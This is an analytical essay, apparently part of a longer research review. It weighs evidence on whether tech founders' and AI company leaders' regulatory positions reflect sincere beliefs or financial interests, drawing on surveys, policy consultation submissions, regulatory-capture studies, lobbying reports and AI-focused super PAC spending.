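The researchers then asked whether regulation should increase, stay the same or decrease in six areas, three of them technological (drones, self-driving cars and internet data) and three not (finance, health insurance, and oil and gas). On a scale where 0 means "increase" and 1 means "decrease", founders were 0.083 points more opposed than Democrats to regulation outside technology and 0.095 points more opposed within it. The gap in areas where founders had no obvious stake was therefore nearly nine tenths as large as the gap in technology. The 0.012 difference between the two gaps was statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the margin of error allows a true difference of about 0.04. The researchers added this test after a reviewer's comment, so it was not among their registered predictions.

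The founders' average score in the same regression matters more for AI than the gap does. They averaged about 0.35 on regulating the three technologies, where 0.5 would mean keeping the rules as they were and lower scores meant more regulation. So founders who wanted more regulation of drones, self-driving cars and internet data outnumbered those who wanted less by roughly 30 percentage points, though founders were less keen on it than Democrats. The hostility to regulation that put them beside Republican donors was mostly about hiring, firing and unions.

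Surveying students made it possible to examine beliefs before much money was at stake. If founders' views come from owning companies, computer science majors should think like other students, but if technology attracts people who already hold those views, the majors should think like founders. Among computer science students, 57 percent chose the statement in favor of redistribution without tight regulation, close to the founders' 60 percent, compared with 39 percent of biology students at the same university. The computer science students also agreed with founders about Uber and the florists. Broockman told Gelfand that the patterns exist before people have "founded companies or thought about stock options".

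### What interests still explain

Broockman and his co-authors concluded that material interests could not explain all of founders' opposition to regulation, but they did not estimate how much these interests do explain. Broockman told Gelfand he was sure that some of founders' political views had to do with self-interest.

Unions are the clearest case. Computer science students agreed with founders about prices but held views similar to other Democrats' on unions. The wish to weaken unions, held by three quarters of founders, therefore seems to develop later, through the experience of running a company or an employer's interest in cheap and flexible labor. Founders were randomly asked about either private-sector or public-sector unions, and 76 percent wanted private-sector unions to have less influence, compared with 72 percent for public-sector unions. This complicates the financial explanation,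 because a software founder has little to lose from a teachers' union. Someone who has come to dislike unions at work, however, may well dislike them everywhere.

The wording experiment also does not rule out material interests. Founders were 0.78 points more likely to call regulation harmful when the industry was technology than when it was finance. The difference was 0.39 for ordinary Democrats. One would expect this if founders were protecting their own industry, but the difference was also 0.78 among Democratic donors, most of whom presumably had no technology company.

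The researchers also acknowledged that a computer science major at Stanford, who has a fair chance of becoming rich in technology, might adopt a founder's opinions early. They replied that this would not explain why the same students want to tax the wealthy or why they side with florists. The reply is persuasive as an argument against short-term calculation, but less so against a general sympathy with entrepreneurs, which would extend to florists and be comfortable for a future entrepreneur to hold.

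Founders also give up nothing by answering a survey, and their answers don't change policy. Broockman and colleagues note that even rational people with strong interests may act on their values when their own choice is unlikely to affect the outcome. This applies to a founder who supports higher taxes in a survey, but not to someone who gives millions to a super PAC or a chief executive whose testimony could change a bill. The founders' donations, like their answers, leaned toward Democrats, but party donations are an imprecise measure of views on taxes.

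### From founders in 2017 to AI companies now

The 2017 survey took place more than five years before ChatGPT appeared. It asked nothing about licensing, safety testing, liability for models, or preemption, and the closest topic it covered was self-driving cars. A person can believe that firing should be easier and also that nobody should release a dangerous model without outside testing, because the two views rest on largely unrelated beliefs about cause and effect. Founders' general distrust of government as a manager does carry over. They were more likely to disagree than agree that the government does a good job of running social programs for the poor, and they preferred private providers. An executive with that outlook might accept that AI is dangerous and still doubt that a federal agency could make it safer.

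The sample also poorly represents the people with the most influence on AI policy. The typical founder surveyed ran a modest-sized company, while a few dozen people at the largest developers, chip makers and investment firms provide most of the testimony and money. An average across 603 founders is weak evidence about any one of them.

Party loyalties have shifted too. Malhotra told Gelfand in 2020 that technology donors would stay with the Democrats and pull the party to the right on regulation. Some did stay, but prominent investors such as Andreessen and Horowitz backed Trump in 2024. Their switch could mean that a strong conviction against regulation eventually outweighed their liberal views on other matters, but it is equally consistent with choosing the party that offered their companies more.

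Since 2023, no survey of similar quality seems to have asked AI founders or investors which AI rules they would accept. More recent surveys cover people around them and mostly ask what AI will do. Wiblin interviewed Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at the Pew Research Center, about Pew's surveys of American adults and AI experts. The interview describes a "night and day" difference between a wary public and very optimistic insiders.

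### What Anthropic's staff expect

In *The AI expectations gap*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked the company's staff and American adults mostly the same questions. Ninety-one percent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the adults. Over half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of American workers.

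*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park 2026), a detailed Korean summary, describes the method. The company polled its own employees from August 9 to 12 and received 1,334 answers from all departments, which it did not weight. That month, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an online panel that people choose to join, and weighted the answers to match the population. The adults could answer "don't know", and the researchers left out those who did, between 12 and 21 percent depending on the question. Employees could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. These differences could move the figures by some points but could hardly produce a gap of 52 points.

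The two groups mostly agreed about what AI can do today, so their disagreement is about the future. Material interest is one possible cause. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes Anthropic as a public company worth $1 trillion, and a valuation like that depends on AI continuing to improve quickly. Employees who hold shares therefore have good reason to hope that the 91 percent are right, which can affect their forecasts.

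Experience at work may matter as much. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents, programs that carry out tasks largely on their own, worked six times as many hours as employees. Of the staff, 59 percent said that AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26 percent of American adults who use AI at work. Someone who watches agents do most of a team's work may simply have better information about what AI can do.

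Selection and leadership could also produce the gap. People who think powerful AI is coming are more likely to apply to Anthropic, and they hear more about it once they work there. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), quoting The Washington Post, reports that Dario Amodei leads the staff with essays, long internal memos and twice-monthly talks. Because Sacher and colleagues surveyed staff only once, they could not separate these causes. Surveying employees before they joined and again after their shares had grown valuable would separate them better, as would surveying people who had left.

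One finding counts against a purely self-interested reading. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. A company that sells automation would benefit more if its staff believed that automation creates plenty of new jobs. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, also relays an Axios report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their companies' most capable models can be released safely. Axios attributes this to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Acting on that view would cost the companies revenue. However, "many" is imprecise, and people who confide in reporters are not a random sample of staff.

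Even a full explanation of the gap would not show what the staff want from government. The survey covered capabilities, adoption, autonomy, time savings and the job prospects of displaced workers. Anthropic says the answers are not company forecasts. An employee who expects Nobel-level AI by 2030 might want strict licensing because they think the technology will be powerful, or no delay because they think it will cure diseases.

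### Sincere beliefs that serve the believer

Experiments on bargaining give a reason to doubt that technology leaders' positions must be either honest belief or cover for profit. A person can sincerely hold a self-serving belief, which is one distorted by what they stand to gain from it.

Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, had pairs of people negotiate under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides. The negotiators' ideas of a fair outcome tended to favor their own side. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reviewed a more revealing series of experiments based on a lawsuit over a road accident. The researchers randomly assigned participants to play the injured plaintiff, who was claiming $100,000, or the defendant. Both read the same case file. Before negotiating, each privately guessed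 what a real judge had awarded after seeing the same materials, with a small bonus for a close guess.

Participants had no reason to exaggerate, since the other side never saw their guesses and an inaccurate guess lost the bonus. Yet plaintiffs' guesses averaged about $14,500 higher than defendants'. The two sides had read the same pages and sincerely formed different opinions of what a neutral judge would do.

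To find out where the difference arose, the researchers varied when participants learned their roles. When participants knew their side before reading the file, 28 percent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 percent when they learned it afterwards. The role seems to affect how people read the file, as they give more weight to the facts that help them. Asking participants to list the weaknesses of their own case made agreement more likely.

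The tendency to judge fairness in one's own favor has held up reasonably well. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got results largely in line with the original. Stark and Milyavsky expanded on two earlier experiments with 468 students from twelve American law schools, randomly assigned to represent one side of a personal injury case. They started from earlier findings that lawyers and law students, on average, judge fairness in their own side's favor and are overconfident about the result. Professional experience does not seem to remove the bias. Babcock and Loewenstein also describe a study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania that found the same bias among people who negotiated real salaries.

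AI executives are like the participants who learned their role before reading the accident file. They already own part of a company when they read new evidence about AI risk, and that evidence is far more ambiguous than an accident file, which leaves more room for biased interpretation. The bias could make an executive alarmed or complacent, depending on which rules suit the company, and the executive could be sincere in either case.

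According to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), leaders of AI companies acknowledge a sizable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity. They justify building them anyway by saying that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. So8res asks whether being paid billions of dollars along the way changes the moral calculation. The argument for racing more safely may be correct, but it is also the one conclusion that lets a person who fears AI keep building it and grow rich. That is a reason to ask for stronger evidence than the leader's own conviction.

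Founders' answers to the flower question also can't rule out self-serving belief. They are evidence that founders don't work out their advantage one issue at a time, but success may still have taught founders that entrepreneurs should be left alone, a lesson they then sincerely apply to everyone. Their support for taxing themselves is harder to explain this way, since nobody has an obvious financial reason to come to believe they should pay more tax.

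The experiments also have limits when applied to executives. The stakes were a few dollars, and it is unclear whether a fortune in shares would bias judgment more, or whether a chief executive with expert staff would be less biased. The plaintiffs' extra $14,500 was also a modest part of a $100,000 claim, so their role influenced their opinions but did not determine them. Most importantly, the researchers assigned roles at random, whereas founders choose theirs, often because of what they already believed.

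## What companies tell governments, and studies of industry influence

Companies that answer government consultations are seeking a result, unlike founders who answer a survey. They put their names to their requests, so researchers can compare the requests with what rivals wanted at the same time. Submissions are also advocacy, and the staff who write them know that journalists and competitors will read them. When the White House sought comments on its AI Action Plan in early 2025, several companies published theirs before the government had released any, according to *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

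### Europe's consultation in 2020

Between February and June 2020, a year before it proposed the AI Act, the European Commission asked for views on regulating AI and received 1,216 replies. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024), in *AI regulation in the European Union*, analyzed 505 of them, leaving out those from private citizens, senders outside the EU and anonymous senders. Companies and business associations sent about 40 percent of the 505.

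Respondents rated the importance of six worries about AI, such as discrimination and threats to safety, on a scale from 1 to 5. They also rated six possible legal requirements, including human oversight, record-keeping and clear liability rules. The table gives the researchers' estimated average for each group.

| Group | Worry about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and business associations | 3.92 | 4.18 |
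| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Nongovernmental organizations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses worried less than every other group and wanted lighter rules, as an interest-based explanation predicts. But their score for mandatory requirements was still above 4, so few of these companies opposed regulation itself. It is easy to agree that oversight matters when no draft law exists. In June 2023, when the European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act, about 150 executives signed an open letter asking for laxer rules.

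Technology firms' score for mandatory requirements was 4.06, compared with 4.22 for other businesses, a gap that chance could easily produce with about 50 technology respondents. If companies simply resisted costs, technology firms should have wanted weaker rules than manufacturers and retailers that only use AI. Technology firms did worry less about AI, by roughly 0.4 points, though the statistical evidence for this is also weak. Tallberg and colleagues suggest that firms familiar with the technology may feel more able to manage its risks, an explanation based on beliefs.

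The gap between business and everyone else was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. Business's predicted support for mandatory requirements fell from 4.4 where the sector was weakest to 4.1 where it was strongest. The researchers had expected this because companies in countries with stronger sectors have more to gain from a permissive European market. But they assumed that companies act for profit, so their results cannot test that assumption. Managers who sincerely thought that the Commission exaggerated the dangers would have given the same answers.

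### Ten thousand comments on the AI Action Plan

President Trump ordered the AI Action Plan in January 2025, and the government took comments until March 15. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 of them. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 closely and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model to label all of them by worldview, such as "accelerationist", "safety advocate" or "national security hawk". Discarding 485 comments as vague or off-topic left 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture investors, and 9,318 from everyone else.

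The labels are rough. In a trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on a comment's worldview about 85 percent of the time, and both models' makers had submitted comments. The researchers' "civil society" category also includes trade associations, JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo, which makes the comparison with industry less clear.

The close reading is more informative. Technology companies and their investors broadly agreed that the United States should lead in AI and that one federal standard should replace differing state laws. The researchers found that their positions otherwise varied. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon emphasized speed, while Microsoft and IBM, where Carvão was once an executive, emphasized trust, documentation and voluntary standards. Venture investors were the most hostile to regulation, and True Ventures called impact assessments of algorithms a "gut punch to startups".

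Many of these differences reflect the companies' products. Meta, which lets anyone download its models, opposed export controls on such models and argued that openness strengthens the United States. Microsoft and Amazon urged wider use of AI in defense and intelligence, where both sell classified cloud services. IBM, which sells to businesses that build on other people's models, asked for a clear division of duties between AI developers and deployers. These requests may be sensible, but most are predictable from each company's business alone.

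Counting submissions can also overstate the number of independent opinions. Carvão and colleagues quote the software company ServiceNow and the drug maker Johnson & Johnson asking, in identical words, for standards that are voluntary "rather than compulsory". Both companies probably took the wording from a common source.

### OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compared

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all develop frontier models and submitted comments in March 2025. If similar interests produce similar positions, their requests should match.

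| Subject | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Federal preemption | Preemption of state laws that affect frontier models | No request |
| Copyright | Protect training on copyrighted work as fair use | Fair use and exceptions for text and data mining | No request |
| Export controls | Keep advanced chips from China while promoting American AI abroad | Warned that the existing rules burden American cloud providers | Stricter controls on chips, and limits on exporting some model weights |

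Any company that sells the same product in all fifty states has a financial reason to want federal preemption of state laws, because complying with one set of rules costs less than complying with many. OpenAI and Google asked for preemption, but Anthropic, which had the same reason, did not.

Copyright presents the same puzzle. Fair use is the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, and a court ruling that it does not apply could cost a model developer billions of dollars. OpenAI's and Google's requests on copyright angered artists. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two nearly identical letters in which an artist and the owner of a small animation business accuse the two companies of demanding "special carve outs in copyright law". Anthropic also stood to gain from a favorable rule, because authors and music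 publishers were suing it at the time.

Anthropic's silence could reflect its beliefs or priorities, but it could also be self-interested. A federal law on preemption or fair use would protect every developer, including those that had not lobbied for it, so Anthropic could leave the unpopular requests to its larger rivals and still benefit. Its silence is therefore much weaker evidence than opposition would have been.

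The companies made different requests on export controls, and their businesses also differ. Google rents computing power to customers around the world, so strict limits on where advanced chips can go cost it sales. Anthropic sells neither chips nor data-center capacity, and tighter controls would slow its Chinese competitors. It also doesn't release its model weights (the trained numbers that make a model work), so limits on exporting weights would mostly affect companies like Meta that do. Anthropic's strictest request therefore cost it little, although it put the company at odds with Google, one of its main investors.

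Anthropic's request for testing is better evidence of belief. It wrote that if AI systems turn out to pose critical national security risks, developers like itself should have to test for them, and it asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, the federal body that evaluates models. Anthropic already ran such tests, so the requirement would have added little to its work. But it was writing to an administration that had just ordered the removal of barriers to AI, and a company that wanted only to please that administration would have left out mandatory testing. Anthropic did present the request in terms of national security, which the administration cared about. That suggests tactics, but a sincere company would have had the same reason to do so.

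### Who supplies the evidence

One fear about consultations is "information capture", a term from the legal scholar Wendy Wagner. Companies know more about their products than regulators do, and they can submit so much technical material that nobody else can keep up. Tran and colleagues looked for signs of this in 40 dockets, the public files in which federal agencies collect comments on a proposed rule or a request for information. They removed duplicates, supplementary files and anything shorter than two pages from the 13,698 comments, then used a language model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

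Companies cited fewer sources than any other group except individuals. A business comment of typical length had about four citations. At the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources, civil society organizations 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Companies mostly cited websites, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the companies' rate.

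This counts against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators through public comments alone, but a citation count is a poor measure of information. A developer can describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything. The websites that companies cited may include both technical reports and marketing, which the researchers did not separate. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the companies' rate, so companies may leave the detailed legal argument to their associations.

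Tran and colleagues describe a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it did not change the binding text of the rule. Love concluded that agencies often acknowledge comments to protect a rule in court. Other research that Tran and colleagues review finds that comments from businesses influence final rules more than comments from other groups.

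The low citation rate is inconsistent with companies' calls for "evidence-based" policy, and Tran and colleagues suspect that such calls may be a way of delaying regulation. But the inconsistency is weak evidence of motive, because a company that sincerely wanted better evidence could also submit a hurried comment with few citations.

### Influence, capture and motive

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compares the comments on the AI Action Plan with the plan itself, using software that groups words into topics. Individuals wrote mainly about what AI would do to their lives, while other groups wrote more about AI development. The finished plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development.

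Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation toward its own benefit and away from the public's. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter warned in 2013 that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not establish capture, because officials may already have wanted the same thing. Trump's order had called for removing barriers to AI before anyone submitted a comment, so the plan might have looked much the same if no company had written. To establish capture by Carpenter's standard, a researcher must say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry intended the change and acted effectively to bring it about.

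Most studies of AI companies' influence address only part of that standard. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, 13 advocacy and 10 influence over academic research. The experts worried most that regulatory capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation or rules that favored some goals over others. The interviews provide informed opinions about how influence works, but the experts had no special access to what executives wanted.

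Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, studied 100 news articles. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and political donations to "ethics washing", and found 249 instances in the articles. The most common categories were attempts to shape public discussion and the evasion or self-serving interpretation of existing law. Nearly half the articles contained an argument defending the conduct, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or amounts to red tape (15).

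The total of 249 depends heavily on how the researchers chose and read the articles. They collected 25 themselves while discussing capture and sampled the other 75 from Reuters coverage around major AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of their own collection but only 3 percent of the Reuters articles. Two people labeled each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, and resolved their differences by discussion.

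Some of the labels also presuppose a motive. "Ethics washing" means posing as a guardian of safety without meaningful action, so anyone who applies the label has already decided that the concern is insincere. Birhane and colleagues call their work descriptive and do not claim that the mechanisms caused any regulatory outcome. Their list helps identify where influence may occur, but it cannot establish why an executive used a particular channel.

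In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analyzed six Senate hearings on AI held in 2023 and 2024, at which 21 people testified for 15 hours. More witnesses came from the technology industry than from any other group. Leach identified three ideas that industry witnesses expressed and senators adopted: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies must lead it. The senators sometimes dropped the witnesses' caveats. For example, Altman said that current systems could not yet help cure cancer, but Senator Richard Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses.

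Some of Leach's examples do not show that ideas passed from industry to the Senate. William Dally of Nvidia told senators that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, but Senator Cory Booker had used the same image two hearings earlier. The largest estimate of AI's benefits, $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause. Senators and critics of the industry evidently held some of these beliefs for their own reasons.

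In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies can use safety work to avoid oversight. A regulator without its own tests may accept a developer's evaluations as the measure of safety, and the developer then chooses what to measure. Several submissions from March 2025 fit this account. IBM preferred voluntary impact assessments to mandatory outside audits, and Google supported publishing reports on its models as long as they did not expose trade secrets. Yet an engineer may design a safety test in good faith and a lobbyist may later cite it as a reason not to regulate, so the effect on oversight does not depend on the engineer's motives.

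### Warnings of catastrophe as a business strategy

Critics on the left, and more recently the Republicans Ted Cruz and JD Vance, have argued that AI executives warn of human extinction because the warnings are good for business. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a newsletter essay from late 2024, disputes this. Stated in full, the critics' argument has four premises:

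1. Leaders of AI companies warn that their own technology could destroy humanity.
2. The warnings benefit their companies by advertising a powerful product, distracting lawmakers from present harms, or justifying rules that smaller rivals cannot afford.
3. The leaders issue the warnings because of these benefits.
4. Governments respond in ways that serve the companies at the public's expense.

If all four are true, the warnings are a device for regulatory capture.

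Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said publicly that AI could lead to human extinction, and Musk has said so for more than a decade.

The second premise combines benefits that conflict, since a warning that distracts lawmakers should lead to few rules, while one that justifies licensing should lead to strict ones. A critic who asserts both can count any outcome as a success for the companies, so each claim needs its own evidence.

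The evidence is mixed on whether warnings about AI serve as advertising. Claiming that a product could end the world implies that it is powerful, which may have helped young laboratories attract money and staff. But companies could succeed without such claims. Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release under Huang, who told a reporter that AI was no different from how microwaves work.

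The distraction version predicts that warnings of catastrophe should be prominent when companies resist regulation. Such warnings were not among the 11 recurring arguments that Birhane and colleagues found, nor among the three ideas that Leach identified in the Senate. Carvão and colleagues found safety advocacy "largely absent" from the industry's comments on the AI Action Plan, with Anthropic the notable exception. The companies usually argued about innovation, competition with China and the cost of inconsistent rules. However, Birhane and colleagues recorded arguments that rationalized capture, so they might have left out warnings that appeared to invite regulation.

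Entry barriers are a more plausible benefit. The testing duties and limits on model weights that Anthropic proposed would burden companies that release open models more than Anthropic. It is unclear from the proposals alone whether such rules would drive out enough competitors for Anthropic to profit.

The third premise is about motive, so studying the channels of influence cannot settle it, but the timing of leaders' statements helps somewhat. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He had no AI laboratory to promote then, though he co-founded OpenAI later that year. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who did not join a large technology company, has issued similar warnings. His example shows that someone can reach this view without an AI company to promote, but it is weak evidence of what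 motivates an executive who has one.

Obsolete also quotes an employee of a leading AI company who had discussed the matter privately with "basically everyone relevant" and thought the concern was usually genuine. The employee was better placed than outsiders to know, but was anonymous and worked for one of the companies in question.

The fourth premise is the weakest, at least in the United States, which has no general licensing requirement for AI. The 2023 warnings did lead to hearings and to Biden's order on reporting safety tests, which Trump revoked in 2025. A critic who argues that the warnings were meant to prevent binding rules would need evidence that lawmakers would have passed such rules without the warnings, since ordinary lobbying against regulation is enough to explain their absence.

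Obsolete replies to the critics that if warnings of extinction served large technology companies, their leaders would be issuing them, yet most played the danger down. In 2016 Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called them overhyped in 2018, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up", meaning AI as capable as people. In late 2024 Musk was the only sitting head of a large technology company who explicitly described AI as a threat to human existence.

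There is also evidence that Zuckerberg expected warnings about AI to hurt his company. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he met Musk in 2014 to persuade him to tone his warnings down, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI. If warnings had been a reliable way to obtain friendly regulation, he would have had less reason to object.

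The reply refutes the claim that extinction warnings are a strategy of the technology industry as a whole, but not a narrower claim about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose interests differ from those of Meta or Nvidia. A laboratory whose main asset is its most advanced model might profit from alarm, while a chip maker or a social media company might profit from calm. The executives who dismissed the danger are therefore not neutral critics of those who warned of it. Obsolete's quotations end in 2024, and the contrast between the two groups is probably less sharp after the grim warnings from industry leaders in September 2026.

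Comparing people inside the same company is one way to test the narrower claim. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and also had a large older business to protect from regulators, so its interests conflicted. In the same year that Nadella said he was not worried, the company's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Both men had the same company interests to consider. Their roles differed, since a chief executive speaks to shareholders and a technology officer works among researchers, but a difference in their beliefs explains their positions at least as well.

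## Lobbying budgets and election spending

Kevin Scott could sign the extinction statement for free, but lobbying and election advertisements cost money, and US law requires companies and donors to report much of what they spend on them. These reports are evidence of revealed preference because they show where spenders thought money would make a difference. They are less informative about which outcome a spender wanted, and they don't include the spender's reasons.

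### What the reports include and leave out

Companies that employ federal lobbyists file quarterly reports that give their total lobbying spending, name the lobbyists, and list the issues discussed, often with bill numbers, and the chambers and agencies contacted. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) describes a typical report. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 lobbying on export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards and other issues, and its lobbyists met members of both chambers and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department.

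Companies do not have to say in federal lobbying reports which side their lobbyists argued. Nvidia, which loses sales to export controls, could list the same subject as Anthropic, which wants the controls tightened. Companies also do not divide their totals by subject, so Meta's figure covers all of its federal lobbying. The reports omit spending in the states, where most AI laws have passed.

Estimates of total AI lobbying have the same gaps. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* counts more than 3,500 people who reported lobbying on AI at least once in 2025, up nearly 170 percent in three years. Someone who raised AI in a single quarter for a hospital chain counts the same as a full-time OpenAI lobbyist. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts lobbyists' income from AI-related work in 2025 at almost $130 million,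 which probably includes fees for other work on the same contracts.

Super PACs, which must stay independent of candidates, may take unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions, but they have to report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). A nonprofit "social welfare" organization, often called a 501(c)(4) after the section of the tax code that covers it, does not have to name its donors. If it gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit as the source, and the original donor stays hidden.

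The recipients of election spending can also be hard to trace. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a digest of reporting by The Intercept, Leading the Future's two party arms paid more than $30 million to newly created Delaware companies for services ranging from advertisements to consulting. Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC in May that these payments conceal which firms did the work. The network says its tactics are legal, and the FEC has too few members in office to rule on the complaint.

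### Lobbying budgets from 2023 to 2026

The large platform companies spend the most on lobbying. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, more than any other company in any industry. Amazon spent $17.89 million, Google's parent Alphabet $13.10 million and Microsoft $9.36 million. Nvidia spent $4.9 million, seven times as much as in 2024. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta also led the big technology companies in the third quarter of 2026, with $5.9 million.

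The AI laboratories initially spent very little on lobbying. Anthropic spent $210,000 in 2023, its first year of lobbying, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. In the first half of 2026 it spent $3.53 million, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI almost doubled its spending to $2.22 million. Google, at about $6.5 million, and Microsoft, at about $5 million, spent roughly the same as in previous years. The half-year figures are from the Financial Times, as summarized in Norwegian by Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

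POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of a government watchdog, finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together reported spending about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter. That was 22 percent more than in the second quarter and nearly 60 percent more than a year before. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

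The growth rates are more reliable than the dollar totals. POGO's figures imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter. But Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, counted $3.17 million for OpenAI and Anthropic combined that quarter and found that Anthropic alone had passed Nvidia, which would put all three at little more than $5 million. The counts may treat outside lobbying firms differently. A company's total should already include what it pays these firms, which also file their own reports, so adding the firms' reports to the company's total would count those payments twice.

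A bigger lobbying budget means that an AI company has more at stake in Washington, whether it wants a law or fears one. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". But POGO also notes that some of the companies that lobby favor more oversight, and Anthropic, which asks for binding safety rules, has outspent OpenAI this year.

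Anthropic also had more at stake than safety rules. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that the company's lobbying spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, while it was fighting the Pentagon over acceptable uses of its models in classified settings. That dispute threatened its government business. Some of the money may have gone toward defending a principle about military use and some toward keeping customers, but the quarterly total doesn't show how much went to each.

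### Gifts to the inauguration

Meta, Amazon and Google also each donated $1 million to President Trump's second inauguration in January 2025, and Altman gave $1 million of his own. Campaign Legal Center describes these donations as the start of the industry's push for influence and argues that the new administration's policies were a clear return on the money.

The gifts fit an interest-based explanation better than most of the spending in this field. They came after the election, so they could buy goodwill or access but could not help anyone win. People who publicly disagreed about the dangers of AI gave the same amount, as one would expect if they all wanted good relations with the new government and their beliefs about AI had little effect on their giving. The claim that the donors got policy in return is harder to support. The 2024 Republican platform had already promised to repeal Biden's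 AI order, so Trump would probably have revoked it without the industry's donations.

### Two election networks

Leading the Future started in August 2025, a month after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws. Public First started some months later to counter Leading the Future. Each has one arm for Democratic races and another for Republican ones.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
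|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Greg and Anna Brockman, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm, Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic (to the nonprofit only), Dario Amodei |
| Money raised | $125 million | More than $80 million by June 2026, by its own account |
| Main vehicle | Super PAC, which reports its donors | Nonprofit, which does not |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
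| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Stated aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards for advanced AI |

Leading the Future copied the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC, Fairshake, spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains that the method is to raise a very large fund, use it to punish candidates who want rules the funders oppose, and support friendly candidates in both parties. Much of the effect comes from fear, since a legislator may drop a bill to avoid becoming the next target.

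Neither network says much about AI to voters. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future funded one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's arms also praised or attacked Trump depending on the audience. The advertisements are therefore no evidence of what the donors believe about AI. They do suggest that the donors cared more about AI policy than about which party won, but that could be true of an investor protecting a portfolio or of someone who fears a catastrophe.

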